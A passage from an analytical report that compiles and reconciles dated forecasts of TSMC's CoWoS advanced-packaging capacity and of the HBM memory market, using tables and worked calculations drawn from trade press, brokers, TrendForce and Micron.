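| 25 August 2023 | Liberty Times, via TrendForce News | 25,000 | TSMC; 5,000 more at other suppliers |
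| Late 2023 | UDN, via Tyson | 35,000† | TSMC |
| 16 April 2024 | Kung, TrendForce research | Nearly 40,000 | TSMC |
| 2024 | TechPowerUp | Over 40,000 | TSMC |
| October 2024 | MoneyDJ, via btarunr | 35,000–40,000† | TSMC |

### The end of 2025

The trade press and the brokers raised their forecasts for 2025 by at least half between August and November 2024, then lowered them in December. In August, DIGITIMES reporters Chen and Shen cited industry sources for a figure of 60,000 wafers per month in *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025*, and linked it to TSMC's purchase of a display-panel factory. DIGITIMES's research arm forecast more than 65,000 that month. In October, MoneyDJ reported 80,000.

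Citi gave the highest forecast, 90,000–100,000 wpm by the end of 2025, as SemiMedia reported on 1 November. Citi also expected annual capacity of up to 700,000 wafers. Steady growth from 35,000 to 95,000 wpm would give 780,000, so Citi must have expected much of the new capacity to arrive late in the year. Zuhair reported in *TSMC To Significantly Upscale "CoWoS" Production Within The Upcoming Quarters* that Commercial Times also gave 90,000.

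On 13 December Commercial Times gave 70,000 instead. Figures over the next eight weeks ranged from 65,000 to 80,000, and in August 2025 DIGITIMES still quoted 65,000 to 75,000.

TrendForce's researchers changed their forecast much less. Kung's April 2024 release projected that planned capacity could nearly double by 2025, which means just under 80,000 wpm. A release in May projected growth of over 70%, or at least 68,000 if the rate applied to year-end capacity. In January 2025 their forecast was 75,000–80,000, according to SemiMedia's *TSMC to expand monthly CoWoS capacity to 70,000 wafers in 2025* (2025), and TrendForce's *CoWoS Expected at Twofold Growth in 2025* (2025) described a doubling. TrendForce News was repeating the newspapers' fluctuating figures over the same months, so attributing every number on a TrendForce page to its researchers would hide this stability.

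In March 2025, TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Capacity Will Continuously Adjust to Meet Actual Demand* attributed a recent adjustment to TSMC's capacity to earlier overbooking by customers, but described the company's expansion plans as largely unchanged.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | wpm | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2024 | Kung, TrendForce research | Just under 80,000†, implied | "Total capacity", apparently TSMC |
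| May 2024 | TrendForce research | At least 68,000†, implied | TSMC |
| August 2024 | Chen and Shen | 60,000† | TSMC |
| August 2024 | DIGITIMES research arm | Over 65,000 | TSMC; 17,000 more at Amkor and ASE |
| 2024 | TechPowerUp | 65,000† | TSMC |
| October 2024 | MoneyDJ, via btarunr | 80,000† | TSMC |
| 1 November 2024 | Citi, via SemiMedia | 90,000–100,000 | TSMC |
| Late 2024 | Commercial Times, via Zuhair | 90,000 | TSMC |
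| 13 December 2024 | Commercial Times, via TrendForce News | 70,000 | TSMC |
| 31 December 2024 | SEMI Vision, via Nenni | 65,000–75,000† | TSMC |
| 2 January 2025 | Economic Daily News, via TrendForce News | 75,000† | TSMC |
| 3 January 2025 | TrendForce research, via SemiMedia | 75,000–80,000 | TSMC |
| 6 February 2025 | Industry sources, via SemiMedia | 75,000–80,000 | TSMC |
| August 2025 | DIGITIMES | 65,000–75,000 | TSMC |

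### The end of 2026

Forecasts for the end of 2026 rose, fell and rose again. In August 2024 Chen and Shen reported 70,000–80,000 wpm. MoneyDJ's October article raised an earlier expectation of 100,000–120,000 to 140,000–150,000, because large AI customers wanted more capacity and TSMC was ordering more equipment. The Commercial Times report that Zuhair summarised gave 130,000.

The 13 December article gave 90,000, which was 38% below the middle of the range MoneyDJ had published less than two months earlier. Some of that drop comes from comparing two publications. But Commercial Times was the source of both the 130,000 and the 90,000, and if Zuhair's undated article came first, the newspaper cut its own forecast by 31%. It had also given 90,000 as the capacity for the end of 2025, so the revision amounts to a one-year delay.

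Forecasts stayed lower through the first half of 2025. In February, industry sources told SemiMedia that TSMC would not reach 150,000 wpm until 2028–2029, two or three years later than MoneyDJ reported. DIGITIMES published the lowest forecast after the December cut, 88,000 wpm, in June, when it expected Nvidia's orders to weaken.

The figures then rose quickly. By August, DIGITIMES quoted about 100,000. Commercial Times reported that TSMC was aiming for 120,000–130,000, according to TrendForce News; the report's figure for current capacity suggests it dates from around the end of 2025. In February 2026, the investment-advisory arm of a life-insurance group forecast 140,000, according to UDN's *AI 加速器需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預期*. That forecast was 59% above the June 2025 low and back at the bottom of the range MoneyDJ had published sixteen months earlier.

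The forecasts made since then differ much less. In March, Zeng (2026), an analyst at IDC, put TSMC's target at 125,000. On 1 July, the Japanese broker Mizuho raised its figure from 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). On 10 July, equipment makers told DIGITIMES that TSMC had originally planned 110,000 for the end of the year but would pass 130,000, according to *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) on the Chinese finance site 东方财富网.

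| Forecast made | Forecaster | wpm | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Chen and Shen | 70,000–80,000† | TSMC |
| 2024 | TechPowerUp | At least 80,000† | TSMC |
| Before October 2024 | Earlier expectation, via btarunr | 100,000–120,000† | TSMC |
| October 2024 | MoneyDJ, via btarunr | 140,000–150,000† | TSMC |
| Late 2024 | Commercial Times, via Zuhair | 130,000† | TSMC |
| 13 December 2024 | Commercial Times, via TrendForce News | 90,000 | TSMC |
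| 31 December 2024 | SEMI Vision, via Nenni | 90,000–110,000† | TSMC |
| June 2025 | DIGITIMES | 88,000 | TSMC |
| August 2025 | DIGITIMES | About 100,000 | TSMC |
| Around the end of 2025 | Commercial Times, via TrendForce News | 120,000–130,000 | TSMC |
| 25 February 2026 | Unnamed advisory firm, via UDN | 140,000 | TSMC, possibly with partners |
| 30 March 2026 | Zeng, IDC | 125,000† | TSMC |
| 16 April 2026 | Investors, from TechNews, via TrendForce News | 115,000–140,000 | TSMC |
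| 15 June 2026 | Economic Daily News, via TrendForce News | 120,000–140,000† | TSMC |
| 1 July 2026 | Mizuho, via TechNews | 140,000†, up from 120,000 | TSMC |
| 10 July 2026 | DIGITIMES, via 东方财富网 | Over 130,000 | TSMC |
| 5 August 2026 | Mydrivers, via TrendForce News | 130,000–140,000 | TSMC |
| 12 September 2026 | TechNews, via AsiaAI.FYI | 130,000 | TSMC |
| Late October 2026 | China Times, via Asianet Newsable | Over 130,000† | TSMC |

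None of the wafer figures in this table comes from TrendForce's research team, even though five of them appeared on TrendForce's website.

### The end of 2027 and after

Estimates for 2027 rose through most of 2026. On 9 March, the Taiwanese broker KGI raised its forecast for the end of 2027 from 155,000 to 170,000 wpm (*Further upside for CoWoS capacity expansion*, 2026). It expected TSMC to convert part of a Chiayi plant planned for SoIC, TSMC's process for stacking chips directly on top of one another. Because the expansion would fall mainly in the second half of 2027, KGI expected the change to add only about 1% to TSMC's revenue that year.

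In June the advisory arm of a life-insurance group, probably the firm UDN had cited in February, raised its forecast from 170,000 to 180,000, according to UDN's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*. In July *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reported market talk of a higher figure. A Chinese report relaying that article called 200,000 a low bar and mentioned hopes of 240,000–260,000 by the end of the year.

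By late October, Tom's Hardware gave a target of 227,000, 46% above KGI's figure before its March revision. KGI raised its own forecast by only 10% and the advisory firm by 6%, so most of the rise comes from switching between sources. Equipment makers hoping for orders may be more optimistic than brokers.

It is also unclear whether the 227,000 is an annual average or a year-end rate. In the same article it follows the figure of 106,000 for 2026, which is Goldman Sachs's average for the year. If 227,000 were also an average, capacity rising steadily from about 142,000 at the end of 2026 would have to reach 312,000 by December 2027, far above every other forecast. The 227,000 is probably a year-end rate, and if so, comparing it with the 2026 average overstates growth.

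| Forecast made | Forecaster | wpm | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2026 | Unnamed advisory firm, via UDN | 170,000 | TSMC, possibly with partners |
| Before 9 March 2026 | KGI | 155,000 | TSMC |
| 9 March 2026 | KGI | 170,000 | TSMC |
| 16 April 2026 | Investors, from TechNews, via TrendForce News | About 170,000† | TSMC |
| 9 June 2026 | Unnamed advisory firm, via UDN | 180,000 | TSMC |
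| 10 July 2026 | Chen, DIGITIMES | At least 200,000† | TSMC |
| 10 July 2026 | Optimists, via 东方财富网 | 240,000–260,000 | TSMC |
| Late October 2026 | Industry estimates, via Tom's Hardware | 227,000† | TSMC |
| Late October 2026 | China Times, via Asianet Newsable | Over 200,000† | TSMC |

TrendForce's 30 April release forecast growth of more than 60% but gave no starting date, so it is hard to place in the table. If the growth takes place during 2027, as 世界新聞網 worded it, a base of 120,000–140,000 wpm leads to at least 192,000–224,000, well above the brokers' 170,000 at the time. If TrendForce measured from the 70,000 of late 2025, the result is only 112,000, less than most forecasters already expected for 2026.

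Forecasts for 2028 have risen even further. In August 2024 the research arm of DIGITIMES expected growth of more than 50% a year from 2023 to 2028. From a base of 14,500 wpm, that means at least 110,000 wpm in 2028. In June 2026 the advisory firm forecast 220,000 wpm for the end of 2028, and in September AsiaAI.FYI relayed a TSMC plan for 260,000 wpm by 2028.

### Annual totals

Some forecasters give wafers per year. If capacity rises steadily, a total converts to a December rate with one formula:

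> December rate = 2 × (annual total ÷ 12) − rate at the end of the previous year

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Year | Wafers | Starting rate, wpm | Implied December rate, wpm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Citi, via SemiMedia | 2025 | 700,000 | 37,500 | 79,000 |
| December 2024 | IDC | 2025 | 660,000 | 37,500 | 72,500 |
| April 2026 | Institutional investors, via TrendForce News | 2026 | 1.3 million | 70,000 | 147,000 |
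| April 2026 | Institutional investors, via TrendForce News | 2027 | 2 million | 147,000 | 187,000 |

The implied rates are rough, because an error of 1,000 wpm in the annual average becomes 2,000 in the December figure. They still help to explain the rise in forecasts for 2027. In April 2026, when brokers forecast year-end rates of about 170,000 wpm, investors were already projecting an annual total that implied 187,000. Part of the later apparent increase to 180,000 and 200,000 was therefore already included in projections of the annual total.

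In November 2026 DIGITIMES estimated that customers would want 2.165 million CoWoS wafers from TSMC in 2027, about 180,000 a month, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. This is a demand forecast, but DIGITIMES also expected TSMC's lines to be full. To meet that demand with a steady rise from 130,000 wpm, TSMC would need about 231,000 wpm by December 2027, close to the 227,000 in the October reports.

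Forecasts can also be roughly compared with customers' bookings. In August, TrendForce News relayed a report by Mydrivers, a Chinese technology site, that Nvidia had reserved 800,000–850,000 of TSMC's CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half the year's capacity. That would be 62–65% of a total of 1.3 million wafers. Morgan Stanley's projection of 595,000 wafers for Nvidia would be 46%, so the two estimates cannot both be right about Nvidia's share of that total.

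### Forecasts for TSMC's partners

Nearly all the year-end figures cover TSMC alone. Adding other suppliers would have raised the Liberty Times forecasts by 25% for 2023 and 20% for 2024. DIGITIMES's August 2024 forecast of 17,000 wafers a month at Amkor and ASE would have added 26% to TSMC's 65,000. JP Morgan also expected UMC, another Taiwanese chipmaker, to have capacity for 5,000–6,000 interposer wafers a month by the second half of 2024. That capacity should not be added to TSMC's, because the interposers still need chips attached to them.

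Forecasts for the partners in 2026 and 2027 are harder to reconcile. Economic Daily News expected them to add 50,000–60,000 wpm in 2026. DIGITIMES forecast demand for 466,000 wafers of CoWoS-like packaging at ASE and Amkor in 2027, which it described as 5.5 times the 2026 level. That implies about 85,000 wafers in 2026, or 7,000 a month. The gap might exist because most of the new lines open only at the end of 2026, or because Economic Daily News counts process steps or companies that DIGITIMES leaves out. For the end of 2027, DIGITIMES gave 45,000 wpm at ASE and 20,000 at Amkor. A scenario that uses an industry-wide total has much weaker evidence for the partners' part than for TSMC's.

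### TSMC's guidance

According to Commercial Times, TSMC's chief executive said the doubling of CoWoS capacity that the company promised in 2023 would be complete by the end of 2024. In May 2024 the company extended the forecast, planning compound growth of over 60% a year until at least 2026, according to Shilov (2024) in *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026*.

To turn that rate into wafers, one has to supply the starting point. With 14,500 wpm, the middle of the outcome estimate for the end of 2023, the calculation is:

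> 14,500 × 1.6³ = 14,500 × 4.096 ≈ 59,000 wpm at the end of 2026

The full outcome range for 2023 gives 53,000–66,000. The multiple of 4.1 agrees with Shilov's statement that capacity would more than quadruple.

The figure of 59,000 wpm for 2026 is a floor, because TSMC guided for growth of *more than* 60% a year. Growth of 90% a year would take capacity to about 99,000 wpm and growth of 108% to about 130,000, and either would be consistent with the guidance. Only growth of 60% or less would prove it wrong. A scenario author who uses 59,000 as TSMC's central forecast is therefore attributing to the company a forecast it didn't make.

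That floor soon proved cautious. In October 2024, TSMC described two doublings, which from the same base give 58,000 wpm at the end of 2025, so in five months the company had brought almost the same level forward by a year.

Journalists sometimes report a minimum growth rate as an exact one. Economic Daily News reported that Jun He, a TSMC vice president, put capacity growth at over 50% a year from 2022 to 2026. The Commercial Times article of December 2024 gave the rate as 50%, next to its forecast of 90,000 wpm for the end of 2026. If both numbers were exact, capacity at the end of 2022 would have been 90,000 ÷ 1.5⁴, or about 17,800 wpm, which is more than TSMC had a year later. The two figures are consistent only if the 50% is a minimum.

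In May 2026 TSMC raised the rate to more than 80% a year for 2022–2027. Focus Taiwan attributes the forecast to B.Z. Tien, another vice president, and applies it to SoIC as well as CoWoS. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* reported that TSMC projected at the same symposium that demand for AI accelerator wafers would grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026. That is about 82% a year, almost the same rate.

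Growth of 80% a year for five years multiplies capacity by 18.9. TSMC has not published its 2022 capacity, but DIGITIMES's figure of 8,000 wpm for June 2023 is a reasonable upper estimate, since TSMC was already expanding by then. The guidance implies a minimum of 151,000 wpm at the end of 2027 if the 2022 figure was 8,000, and 113,000 if it was 6,000. The May 2024 rate of 60%, continued for one more year, would have implied 95,000. TSMC's minimum has probably risen, but it is still below every forecast made this year for the end of 2027, which range from KGI's 155,000 to the optimists' 260,000.

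## Collecting the HBM forecasts by date: TrendForce, banks and the memory makers

TrendForce mostly forecasts HBM in wafers and in volume, which memory makers measure in bits. Micron has regularly forecast the whole market in dollars since 2024. The main tables below therefore keep bits, wafers and dollars in separate columns. Growth rates are the same in bits and gigabytes because a byte is eight bits.

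### Volume in 2024

In June 2023 TrendForce forecast that AI accelerators would contain 290 million GB of HBM that year, nearly 60% more than in 2022, and that the total would grow by 30% or more in 2024. The count covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, AMD's MI200 and MI300, and Google's TPU. The same release forecast similar growth of 30–40% in advanced packaging for 2024.

TrendForce raised its HBM forecast twice in the next nine months. Later in 2023 it expected suppliers' output to rise 105% in 2024, according to I-Connect007's *Suppliers Amp Up Production, HBM Bit Supply Projected to Soar by 105%*. On 18 March 2024, its senior vice president Avril Wu put the increase at around 260% (*2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*).

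The June 2023 forecast counts memory inside finished accelerators, while the other two count what suppliers make. Output also includes stacks that buyers keep in stock, stacks lost when a package fails, and stacks for other kinds of processor. This difference in scope could explain part of the rise from 30% to 105%, but probably not much. If output in 2023 was about 290 million GB, the same as the memory used in accelerators, 105% growth would bring it to 595 million GB in 2024, while 30% growth would bring accelerator use to only 377 million GB. Stocks, losses and other products would have to account for the remaining 218 million GB, more than half the amount used in accelerators.

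The March figure is ambiguous. Growth of 260% literally multiplies volume by 3.6, but writers often use such a percentage loosely to mean 2.6 times. Micron's later figures support the literal reading. The company put the HBM market at about $4 billion in 2023 and $16 billion in 2024, a fourfold rise. That implies the average price rose by 11% if volume was multiplied by 3.6, or by 54% if it was multiplied by 2.6. Some increase is likely because buyers were moving to newer and more expensive generations of HBM, but 54% in a year is hard to believe.

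TechInsights' *Memory Market Outlook* separately estimates that HBM demand grew by 150% in 2023 and by over 200% in 2024. The 2024 estimate is compatible with the 3.6-fold increase in TrendForce's March forecast, though that forecast may have been somewhat high. For 2023, TechInsights' rate is more than twice the nearly 60% that TrendForce forecast for accelerators, so one firm's growth rate should not be applied to another firm's starting level.

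The lead time for the equipment that makes TSVs limits how late a forecast for the year can change. TrendForce estimated in 2023 that suppliers needed nine to twelve months to receive and test this equipment, and expected most of the new capacity by the second quarter of 2024. By March 2024, most of the machines that would determine that year's output must have been on order, so the March forecast was closer to a count of orders than the June 2023 forecast could have been.

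| Forecast for 2024 made | Forecaster | Bits | Wafers | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2023 | TrendForce research | Up 30% or more, in accelerators | – | – |
| Later in 2023 | TrendForce research, via I-Connect007 | Supply up 105% | – | – |
| 18 March 2024 | TrendForce research | Supply up about 260% | About 250,000 a month at year-end, 14% of DRAM capacity | 20.1% of DRAM revenue |
| 2024 | TrendForce research, via TechPowerUp | – | 35% of advanced-node wafer input at year-end | – |
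| 2024 | TrendForce research | 5% of DRAM capacity | – | More than 20% of DRAM's value |
| 18 December 2024 | Micron | – | – | $16 billion |

### Reading the wafer and revenue shares

The table's figures for HBM's share of wafers, 14% and then 35% a few months later, aren't directly comparable because they have different denominators. The 14% is a share of all DRAM capacity, which implies a total of about 1.8 million wafers a month. The 35%, which TechPowerUp relayed, is a share of wafers on the most advanced processes only. If HBM used 250,000 wafers a month in both cases, advanced processes accounted for about 714,000 of the 1.8 million.

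HBM's share of bits is much smaller than its share of wafers. In June 2024, in Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said that HBM3E takes about three times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same number of bits. TrendForce attributed the difference to yields of around 50–60% and a wafer area 60% larger. With this ratio, 14% of wafers should produce about 5% of bits:

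> (14 ÷ 3) ÷ (14 ÷ 3 + 86) = 5.1%

That matches TrendForce's 5% for 2024, so its wafer and bit forecasts are at least consistent with each other. The match is partly luck, because the 14% is a year-end figure and many ordinary DRAM wafers are made with older processes that fit fewer bits on a wafer.

In March 2025 Micron expected the ratio of HBM wafers to DDR5 wafers needed for the same number of bits to rise with HBM4, the generation after HBM3E, and to exceed four to one with HBM4E after that. When the ratio goes from three to four, the same number of HBM wafers produces 25% fewer bits relative to DDR5. Anyone forecasting HBM wafers for 2027 therefore needs to specify which generation the lines will be making.

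TrendForce forecast that HBM would reach 20.1% of DRAM revenue "by the end of 2024", compared with 8.4% for 2023. The firm put SK Hynix's fourth-quarter DRAM revenue at $10.46 billion and its market share at 36.6%, according to TechPowerUp, so the whole DRAM market was about $28.6 billion. Epoch AI estimates HBM revenue in that quarter at $7.5 billion, or 26% of the market. If TrendForce meant the last quarter, its forecast was too low. It more likely meant the whole year, since it compared the figure with one for all of 2023. HBM sales were much lower in the early quarters, so the fourth-quarter share is only a partial check on a full-year forecast.

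### Samsung's lines and Samsung's sales

In TrendForce's March 2024 forecast, Samsung had the most HBM capacity. eeNews Europe reported that the forecast put Samsung at around 130,000 wafers a month by the end of the year and SK Hynix at around 120,000. These two figures already add up to the forecast's rounded total of 250,000, leaving no capacity for Micron.

Even with production lines in place, a memory maker can't supply HBM for Nvidia's accelerators until Nvidia has qualified each product by testing whether the stacks meet its requirements. In its 2024 release on wafer input, TrendForce listed SK Hynix and Micron as already shipping HBM3E to Nvidia, while Samsung, which used an older DRAM process, had yet to complete validation. TrendForce later found that Samsung began concentrated HBM shipments only towards the end of that year. In a 2026 report, the investment bank William Blair still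 described Samsung as facing "qualification challenges" as it reorganised its DRAM plans around HBM.

By a rough calculation, Samsung's share of HBM sales in the fourth quarter of 2024 was well below its share of forecast wafer capacity. SK Hynix said HBM was 40% of its DRAM revenue that quarter, or about $4.2 billion. Micron's HBM revenue was probably around $0.8 billion, judging from its results for the fiscal quarters on either side. Subtracting both from Epoch AI's $7.5 billion total leaves about $2.5 billion for Samsung. That is about a third of sales, compared with 52% of forecast capacity, in the quarter when Samsung's shipments finally picked up.

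This comparison is unfair to the forecast for several reasons. HBM takes more than six months to produce, so wafers started in December 2024 became sales in 2025. Samsung was also selling more of the older, cheaper generations. And Epoch AI's quarterly total depends on outside estimates of each supplier's market share. But these effects would have to be very large to explain a gap of nearly 20 percentage points.

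Many of the stacks that Samsung did sell probably never went into the accelerators counted in AI scenarios. The stacks that SemiAnalysis estimates Samsung exported to China in December 2024 would account for more than half of the $2.5 billion. Anyone who took TrendForce's 130,000 wafers as supply for Nvidia would have badly overestimated that supply.

Samsung's delay is good evidence that forecasters overestimated its supply, but only weak evidence that their forecasts of the total were too high, because the industry as a whole did not fall short in the same way. SK Hynix held more than 90% of the HBM3 market in March 2024, and William Blair now puts its share at about 60%, so other suppliers did enter the market. Total HBM sales in 2024 also exceeded the estimate Micron made that December.

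### Micron's figure for 2025

Micron's statements make the cleanest series, because one company estimated the same quantity on known dates. According to an investor's posted notes from the *Deutsche Bank Technology Conference* (2024) in August, Micron estimated the 2023 HBM market at $4 billion and about 1.5% of the industry's DRAM bits. A month later, Micron repeated both figures in its *Fiscal Q4 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) and forecast more than $25 billion and around 6% of bits for 2025.

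In December 2024, Mehrotra raised the forecast to more than $30 billion in Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024). In March 2025, he raised it again to more than $35 billion in Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). The forecast thus rose by 40% in six months. It then stayed about the same, and in December 2025 Micron put the year's total at about $35 billion.

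| Forecast for 2025 made | Forecaster | Bits | Wafers | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | TrendForce research, via TelecomLead | 10% of DRAM | About 25% of DRAM wafers, implied | Over 30% of DRAM revenue |
| 25 September 2024 | Micron | About 6% of DRAM | About 16% of DRAM wafers, implied | Over $25 billion |
| 18 December 2024 | Micron | – | – | Over $30 billion |
| 20 March 2025 | Micron | – | – | Over $35 billion |
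| 25 June 2025 | Micron, via *Earnings call transcript* | – | – | $35 billion |
| 17 December 2025 | Micron | – | – | About $35 billion |

The forecasts were revised so quickly that their dates matter. In December 2024, The Next Platform's *Micron Is Fashionably Late To The HBM Party, But Not Too Late* placed the $25 billion forecast two quarters earlier, which would be June. Micron's prepared remarks include a market total in September but not in June. Dating the forecast to June would add three months to its horizon and make the later revision look slower than it was.

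Micron also raised its estimate of the 2024 market, from $16 billion in December 2024 to $18 billion by June 2025. The higher figure comes from Investing.com's summary of the June earnings call, published with an *Earnings call transcript*, which reported that executives expected the market to grow from $18 billion to $35 billion. It isn't in Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). With both estimates raised, the forecast growth rate hardly changed, from at least 88% to 94%. About three-quarters of the increase in the 2025 forecast, from $30 billion to $35 billion, came from the higher estimate for 2024, a year that was nearly over when Micron gave the $16 billion figure.

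Micron calls its figure the "total addressable market", a term that can include orders nobody can fill. The revenue-based total in Epoch AI's *Methodology* suggests that the gap between Micron's figure and actual sales was small for 2025. Goldman Sachs's $36 billion supports Micron's final number but is little evidence of how well banks forecast, since it dates either from after Micron's forecast had stopped rising or from an unknown earlier time.

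Suppliers described themselves as sold out through all of these revisions. SK Hynix had sold out its 2024 HBM by March of that year, eeNews Europe reported, and in June 2024 Micron said it had sold out for both 2024 and 2025. But being sold out means only that customers have claimed the planned output, so a scenario author should not treat it as a ceiling on supply. Micron's HBM shipments exceeded its plans in each of the next two fiscal quarters for which it gave a 2025 market forecast above $30 billion. It credited better yields and a faster capacity ramp for the first of them. SK Hynix's HBM revenue rose from about $2.7 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $4.2 billion in the fourth, although it had already sold out for the year.

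Micron forecast its own market share more accurately. In June 2024 it expected its share of HBM to match its share of DRAM, which The Next Platform put at 20–25%, sometime in 2025. Micron later narrowed the date to the second half of the year, and in March 2025 to the fourth quarter. Its HBM revenue of nearly $2 billion in the quarter that ended in late summer 2025 was about 21% of Epoch AI's total for the third calendar quarter, so it was roughly on schedule. However, Epoch AI's total partly relies on an estimate of Micron's share, so the comparison shows little more than that the figures are consistent.

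### How much of the 2025 error was price

Micron's September 2024 forecast of $25 billion compares with an outcome of $35 billion, a signed log error of 0.34. For a scenario about chips, only the part that comes from volume matters. Revenue is price times volume, so the error splits exactly into two parts:

> ln(revenue outcome ÷ forecast) = ln(volume outcome ÷ forecast) + ln(price outcome ÷ forecast)

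Micron gave enough information in September to work out what it was assuming. HBM's share of DRAM bits was to rise from 1.5% in 2023 to 6% in 2025, a factor of 4. Micron also expected demand for DRAM bits as a whole to grow by a percentage in the high teens in 2024 and the mid-teens in 2025. Taking these as 18% and 15%, HBM volume grows by a factor of 5.4:

> 4 × 1.18 × 1.15 = 5.4

The forecast had revenue growing from $4 billion in 2023 to $25 billion in 2025, a factor of 6.25. Nearly all of that growth was to come from volume, since the number of bits sold was to grow by a factor of 5.4 and the average price per bit by about 15%.

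Calculating the outcome also requires HBM's actual share of DRAM bits in 2025. DRAM demand grew slightly faster than Micron had assumed, since by June 2025 the company expected growth in the high teens for that year as well. The table shows the split for four possible HBM shares.

| HBM's actual share of DRAM bits in 2025 | Error from volume | Error from price | Price compared with Micron's assumption |
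|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (Micron's forecast) | 0.03 | 0.31 | 36% higher |
| 7% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 17% higher |
| 8% | 0.31 | 0.02 | 2% higher |
| 10% (TrendForce's forecast) | 0.54 | −0.20 | 18% lower |

TrendForce expected HBM to reach 10% of DRAM bits in 2025, according to TelecomLead's *HBM to double DRAM share by 2025 amid oversupply concerns*, while Micron expected around 6%. If TrendForce was right, Micron's forecast was further off in volume than in dollars. If Micron was right, it forecast the memory supply almost perfectly and got only the price wrong.

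Both ends of the table look unlikely. Micron said in September 2024 that it had already set its 2025 prices. A market price 36% above Micron's assumption that month would have required much higher prices at its competitors or a much more expensive mix of products. A move towards twelve-layer HBM3E could have contributed, since TrendForce expected these stacks to make up more than half of HBM3E demand, but 36% is a large difference for that to explain.

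At the three-to-one ratio, TrendForce's 10% forecast requires a quarter of all DRAM wafers, or about 450,000 a month if total capacity stayed the same. The industry was expected to end 2024 with capacity for 250,000 HBM wafers a month, so with a steady ramp it would have had to reach 650,000 by December 2025 to average 450,000 over the year. HBM's use of more advanced processes reduces the number of wafers needed, but probably not by enough to make up the shortfall.

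That leaves a share of perhaps 7–8%, with volume accounting for half or more of the error. The estimate is rough and sensitive to rounding. If Micron's "around 6%" was really 6.5%, its assumed price rise falls from 15% to 6%. The error may also have been smaller than 0.34, because "over $25 billion" was a floor. Some of it may be neither price nor volume, because Micron's revision of its 2024 figure suggests that it had been underestimating the market.

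In June 2024, Micron said it expected bits in the HBM market to grow at a compound rate "well above 50%" over the next few years, according to a summary by GuruFocus (2024). This was right but not very informative because, like TSMC's guidance for CoWoS, it gave a minimum rather than a central forecast. The September forecast implied growth of about 133% a year from 2023 to 2025.

### The forecasts for 2028 and 2030

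In December 2024, Micron expected the HBM market to quadruple from $16 billion in 2024 to $64 billion in 2028, and to exceed $100 billion by 2030. It noted that $100 billion was more than the whole DRAM industry, including HBM, in 2024. A year later, it expected the market to reach about $100 billion in 2028, two years sooner than it had forecast before.

| Forecast made | 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
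| 18 December 2024 | Over $30 billion | $64 billion | Over $100 billion |
| 17 December 2025 | About $35 billion | About $100 billion | – |

The forecast for 2028 rose by 56% in one year. About a third of the increase came from the higher figure for 2025, and the rest from faster expected growth afterwards. The older forecast implied growth of 29% a year from 2025 to 2028, and the newer one implies about 42%, which Micron rounds to 40%.

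Micron gave no separate forecast for 2026 on either date. Assuming steady growth between the years it did give, the older forecast implies about $39 billion in 2026 and the newer one about $50 billion, a rise of 29%. The newer forecast also implies about $70 billion in 2027. These interpolations are useful for comparison with a scenario, but they are not Micron's guidance and shouldn't be scored as if they were.

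Neither long-range forecast included a share of bits, so it is unclear whether Micron moved the $100 billion forward because it expected to sell more memory or to charge more per gigabyte. Ordinary DRAM prices were rising by December 2025, so a higher HBM price is probably at least part of the explanation.

### Supply for 2026 and 2027

Expectations for 2026 fell and then rose. TrendForce was already addressing worries about oversupply when it forecast that HBM bits would double in 2025. Talks on 2026 prices opened in May 2025 with HBM3E well below its 2025 price, but by December TrendForce expected the price to rise slightly. That month, Micron announced that it had agreed on price and volume for all of its 2026 HBM supply, including HBM4.

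These agreements make the dollar value of Micron's 2026 supply unusually predictable. The volume that the industry will ship is still uncertain, as it was in 2024 and 2025 when supply was also sold out, and yields on a product that is still ramping can be higher or lower than planned.

Micron reports that it is ahead of plan so far. Manish Bhatia, who runs its operations, told a J.P. Morgan conference on 20 May 2026 that HBM4 shipments for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform had begun in March and were ramping at roughly twice the pace of twelve-layer HBM3E (S&P Global, 2026). He said yields were improving faster than expected, and he expected the industry's supply constraints to last well beyond 2026. SK Hynix's executives expect demand to exceed supply until 2030. Both companies benefit when customers fear a shortage and commit early, so their demand forecasts deserve more caution than their shipment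 reports.

William Blair estimates that SK Hynix now puts more than half of its DRAM wafer output into HBM. If so, the company could not double its HBM output even by switching all its other DRAM wafers to HBM, which would mean giving up its other DRAM customers.

Ordinary DRAM has also become a more attractive use of those wafers. William Blair estimates gross margins of 55–65% on HBM, compared with 25–45% on DRAM historically. But Micron guided for a company-wide gross margin of 81% in the quarter that ended around May 2026, which it could reach only if its other products earned more than William Blair's range for HBM.

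This makes HBM's share of DRAM revenue, which TrendForce often cites, a poor guide to supply in 2026. Suppose HBM brings in $30 billion and other DRAM $70 billion, giving HBM a 30% share. If HBM revenue then grows 40% while the price of other DRAM doubles, HBM's share falls to 23%, even though suppliers have shipped more HBM.

For 2027, the memory makers' construction schedules are more informative than their market forecasts. Micron said in March 2025 that it would meet HBM requirements through 2026 from its existing plants. A new packaging plant in Singapore is due to add HBM capacity from 2027. In March 2025, Micron's first new DRAM factory in Idaho was due to provide "meaningful" output starting in fiscal 2027. Three months later, Micron expected the first wafers in the second half of calendar 2027, with customer qualification still to follow. Most of that period falls in fiscal 2028,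 because Micron's fiscal year ends around the end of August. The factory, which might have helped supply the HBM market in 2028, was delayed while the forecast for that market was rising from $64 billion to $100 billion.

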